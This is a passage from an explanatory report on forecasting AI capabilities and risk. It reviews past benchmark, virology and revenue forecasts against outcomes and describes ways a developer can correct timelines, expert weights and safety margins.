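The records may be too poor to show whether a forecast was right. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely, especially on damage. Even the number of ransomware groups in 2024 was 68 by one count and 95 by another, so a model that predicted 80 was 18% too high by the first count and 16% too low by the second.

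People who already know what happened may build the answer into the model. Using simulated experts makes this worse, because of the leakage *AI forecasting in 2026* describes in tests on past events. A backtest on 2024 also mainly tests the baseline, because attackers had much weaker AI then.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing estimates of uplift through partial validation, which checks one component of a risk model against an experiment. The laboratory trial allows such a check. Before the results, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what percentage of novices would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A risk model that used the 27% forecast would have overestimated that step, and any total calculated by multiplying by it, about fivefold.

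The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but it is uncertain whether they were also wrong about how much AI helps. Their forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

A developer can also have two teams model the same scenario without seeing each other's work. If one team estimates yearly losses of €100 million and the other €500 million, they can swap inputs one at a time to find out why. If the higher estimate drops to €150 million when it uses the other team's number of attackers, most of the difference comes from that number, and the developer knows what to research next. Agreement between the teams is reassuring only if they used different evidence. Weather forecasters also weight each model by its past accuracy, but no model of AI catastrophes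 has a track record.

When there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts, the developer can still test a model's stability. Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether the result changes much when an uncertain input varies, and whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates. A stable model can still be wrong, but its conclusions depend less on any one estimate.

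### The record on benchmarks

The 2022 tournament provides some of the oldest forecasts with known results. Superforecasters and domain experts gave these probabilities to what AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
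| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters by more. However, the four results all reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. A developer should therefore score such a rule alongside its experts to see what the experts add.

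Forecasters made a larger error on the virology test, which is closer to biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, more than five years earlier. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* notes that the first model to beat the median virologist had already come out in February 2024.

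The experts had said that reaching this level would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. By their reasoning, the 0.3% estimate was out of date within months. But when Parry and colleagues asked a different panel after o3's result, the median was again 0.3%, even with a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Either the first panel overestimated how much the test mattered or the second didn't take the result into account, and nothing that has happened since can settle which.

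Forecasts for 2025 from people who followed AI closely were better. The survey behind Epoch AI's analysis had 421 participants, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
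| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the test most relevant to cyber risk. Some participants had expected developers to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. Published scores depend on both how well models perform and which results companies choose to release, so a developer should forecast these separately.

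The RE-Bench result also tests a trend forecast. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts on the benchmark in December 2026, with an interval starting in August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro passed the human baseline about a year before the expected date but within the interval, though on only five of the seven tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that its own trend method would have underestimated the previous year's progress, and by more if it included data from before 2023.

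Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. The project estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. Its later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 90% it takes about 13.

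Some forecasts for 2026 look too cautious, though most can't be scored until the year ends. In a spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. That was slightly below both medians, but more than seven months of the year remained. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions of things AI would not do that year. By August, at least one seemed to have failed, because a model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play.

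### Two benchmarks that rose quickly

Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 are useful tests of forecasters who predicted scores on them, because models' first scores on both were very low. Models already scored over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, according to the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were about 8%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

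A straight line through the scores of 8% in January 2025 and 37% in November 2025 would have predicted about 72% for November 2026. An S-curve through the same scores would have predicted about 85%. The straight line came closer to the latest score, although S-curves usually fit benchmark scores better. The comparison is rough because the model used tools to get the latest score.

When ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, launched in March 2026, forecasters had no trend to extend. People could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes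 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A forecast made in March that no model would reach 50% in 2026 would have been wrong on both set-ups. By early December, a forecast that no model would reach 90% would have been wrong only on the adapted set-up.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found such problems throughout the record. New benchmark versions did not always keep the same scale, test procedures changed, and many results came from a few sources. For example, Epoch AI first gave the 2025 OSWorld result as 66.3%, which also appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. A developer should therefore record the benchmark version, set-up and source in the original question.

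### Whether the errors run in one direction

Most errors in benchmark forecasts were underestimates, especially among forecasters who did not specialise in AI. The overestimates came mainly from people who expected very rapid progress. The two groups need different corrections, so a developer should check the record of the people it consults instead of assuming that forecasters underestimate progress.

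The record on real-world effects is shorter and more mixed. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half, but overestimated public concern about technology and novices' success in the laboratory. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. With the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion and the fastest growth that many participants assumed, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The revenue figures don't fit a general rule that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly in practice.

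OpenAI's higher risk rating is also a judgement about what its models could do rather than a measure of harm, and the company made it partly as a precaution. Errors in forecasting technological progress may not be limited to AI either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but it removed 0.01 million.

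These results don't show whether forecasts of AI-enabled deaths are too high or too low. Many of the tournament's resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, as almost any low forecast would have predicted. Because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, a developer can correct the date at which it expects a capability, but it shouldn't double its estimate of catastrophic risk. The link from capability to harm remains a separate, very uncertain estimate.

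### Using past errors to correct the next forecast

If past ranges were too narrow, the developer can widen new ones. In the earlier example, 80% ranges contained only 60% of the answers. If the errors were bell-shaped, the ranges should have been about 1.5 times as wide (1.28/0.84). Widening a timeline estimate by this factor on a logarithmic scale would change its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles from 4, 8 and 16 months to about 3, 8 and 23 months. A developer that plans for the 10th percentile would then need its safeguards about a month sooner.

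If past capabilities consistently arrived sooner than forecast, the developer can also make the central date earlier. Suppose five capabilities arrived, on average, after 70% of the expected wait. A full correction would shorten an 8-month forecast to 5.6 months. A pattern in five cases could be a coincidence, so until there are more cases, it is more sensible to apply half the correction on a logarithmic scale, which gives 6.7 months.

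Giving more weight to sources that have been accurate can mislead a developer. Bayes' rule multiplies each source's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. If a developer started with equal weights and applied this rule to the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, the domain experts would get about 98% of the weight and the superforecasters 2%. If it treated the four related results as one, the experts would get 74%. Neither figure would be a safe guide to biological risk, because superforecasters later predicted the laboratory trial better than virologists did. The developer should keep separate weights for different kinds of question and change them slowly.

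The last correction is to the safety margin. Measure 4.1 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties a margin must take into account. In the earlier example, the tier was at 185, and past test errors with a standard deviation of 3 points put the highest acceptable score at about 175. If later checks show that the standard deviation was really 5, the limit falls to about 172, and a model that scored 174 no longer passes.

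When a forecast error falls outside the expected range, the developer should also look for the assumption that failed. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, and updating a risk model when important evidence changes as well as on fixed dates. If the forecast missed because a benchmark changed its scoring, the developer needs a better forecasting question. If models improved faster than expected, the developer should correct the growth rate once, then recalculate every timeline that used it, along with the margins. Adding a separate allowance to each would count the same error several times.
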